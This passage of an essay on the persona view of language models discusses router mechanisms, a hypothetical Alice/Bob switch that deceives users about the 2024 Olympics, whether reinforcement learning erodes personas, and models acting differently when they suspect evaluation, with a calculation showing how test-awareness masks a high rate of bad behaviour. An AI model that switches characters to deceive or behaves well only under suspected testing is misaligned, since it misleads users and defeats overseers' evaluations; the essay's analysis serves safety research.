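The router view lies between the two. A simple mechanism selects the character, and the choice can serve a goal that none of the characters has. If developers trained a model to keep users engaged, it might learn to switch characters whenever a user seemed bored, even if none of the characters wanted to keep users engaged.

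Marks and colleagues also mention the possibility that the model simulates a whole story and not just a speaker. In a story that tends to go the Assistant's way, coin flips would often land in its favour. A story could also have a helpful assistant turn bad late on, even though nothing in the character's earlier psychology suggested it would.

The coin-flip results fit several of these views, so they can't show which is right. Nguyen leaves open whether the Assistant's traits leak into the user's lines or training has biased the predictor itself. He proposes training models into distinct characters to see whether the bias changes with the character. Another useful variant would have the coin decide what two strangers do. If the bias persisted, it would look more like a general tilt towards pleasant outcomes than a preference about the Assistant's own work.

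Models probably differ in how far the Assistant persona extends beyond the Assistant's own turns. The 2026 post *what would it mean if assistants are privileged* describes informal attempts to have models write the user's side of a conversation. Qwen 3 32B could write as a recognisable user, but Gemma 4 31B usually either repeated one token endlessly or started answering as the Assistant. The post also describes work by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, who examined a model as it processed a user's message about their painkiller dose. When the dose was dangerous, they could read words such as "unsafe" from the model's activations before the end of the user's sentence. In the base model, the readable words concerned pain and feelings instead.

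### Deception without a deceitful character

A router could make a model deceptive even if all its characters were honest. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics.

The model could learn to play an Alice who knows the results and lies about them. Or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob honestly doesn't know, and Alice isn't the one answering. The user receives the same false impression either way, but the two versions should respond differently to further tests:

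| Test | Alice is lying | Bob has replaced Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the Olympics and another event from 2023 in one message | Answers the second question | Knows about neither |
| Use a probe trained on characters who lie | Detects lying | Detects nothing |
| Steer the model away from dishonesty | More likely to give the results | Little change |

These predictions aren't certain, since a router might switch back to Alice for the second question. But the example shows how an audit of character could fail. A developer who interviewed Alice and Bob separately would correctly conclude that both were honest, but wrongly predict that the model doesn't deceive anyone. The developer would be missing the rule for switching between them, which is a fact about the mechanism.

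### Whether reinforcement learning weakens the persona

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, whatever process produced them. Networks trained this way from random weights, without human games, have become superhuman at chess and Go, so purposeful behaviour can arise without a persona. As reinforcement learning takes up more of a language model's training, more of the model's behaviour might come from strategies that a persona-level description would miss.

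*how does reinforcement learning affect models*, a short 2026 post, cites written reasoning as evidence that reinforcement learning does more than select among human-like characters. Strong reinforcement learning can make this reasoning harder for people to read, whereas selection alone should have kept it human-like. The post doesn't measure how much training this takes. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their model covers reasoning at all, because a network may treat it as a calculation and not as something the Assistant is thinking.

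*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* describes a reasoning routine that depends little on character. The model writes an answer, writes "wait", tries another and picks the best. Character affects which answers the model writes and which one it picks, but training can improve the routine itself. A larger concern in the post is that the training text contains no superintelligent AI for a future model to imitate, so the character would have to develop beyond any example. One commenter replies that traits strengthened throughout training would probably persist, because a model never starts again from scratch.

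Marks and colleagues give two reasons why personas might last. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities that a base model already has, although the evidence on this is mixed. Its data are also mostly conversations, which a model can fit more easily by adapting its existing ability to simulate people than by developing into a new kind of agent. Text about earlier chatbots also enters the training data of later ones, which gives new models a better-documented character to play. Marks and colleagues expect persona-based prediction to become less reliable if developers train models for work unlike anything characters in the text do, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor readings.

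They also report that the persona selection model didn't seem to become a weaker predictor during 2025, although post-training grew substantially that year. This is their impression from working with these models, and they offer no measurements to support it. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the same ideas, lists two points on which the company is less confident, the effect of longer post-training and how complete the account is.

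The evidence from 2026 is mixed and mostly indirect. Nguyen's OLMo results suggest that reinforcement learning does not cause the Assistant's preferences to spread to the user's lines. In the Instruct version, it added no bias on plain text but some on text in chat format. In the Think version, the bias stayed near the base model's level throughout. These results show where the Assistant's traits appear, but not how well those traits predict the Assistant's own behaviour.

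Other results show behaviour that depends little on the persona. When *what would it mean if assistants are privileged* had Qwen 3 write as a user, phrases typical of its reasoning, such as "Okay, I'm trying to figure out", appeared in the user's lines. This looks like a reasoning habit that has spread across characters, and no description of the user would have predicted it. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), which proposes a way to preserve models' ability to play assigned characters during reinforcement learning, found that test scores usually varied less across personas for larger models in a family. If a persona barely changes a model's accuracy, it can't predict accuracy well, though it may still predict tone.

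A direct test would use checkpoints from one long reinforcement learning run. At each checkpoint, researchers would write a short description of the model's character from some of its conversations and measure how much the description improved predictions of its behaviour in others. If the improvement shrank as training went on, the persona would be losing its predictive value. None of these sources reports such a test.

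### Labels earned in tests

A trait label can also fail because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents that described it as adding type hints (notes on what kind of data a function expects) to its Python code only during evaluation. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. The persona account explains this well, because the documents describe a character with that habit. But anyone who had seen the model only in tests would have expected it to add type hints everywhere.

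The error can be large when the trait concerns safety. If a model suspects a test in a share s of cases, then

observed rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model behaves badly 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of a developer's evaluations, the developer will observe a rate of 2.9%. If it suspects one in only 5% of real conversations, the rate in use will be about 19%. The label "safe" would fit the model's behaviour in the evaluations but not in use. More tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 2.9%. To find the difference, the developer would have to vary how much a prompt looks like a test while keeping the request the same, and that works only if the model takes some of the prompts for ordinary use.
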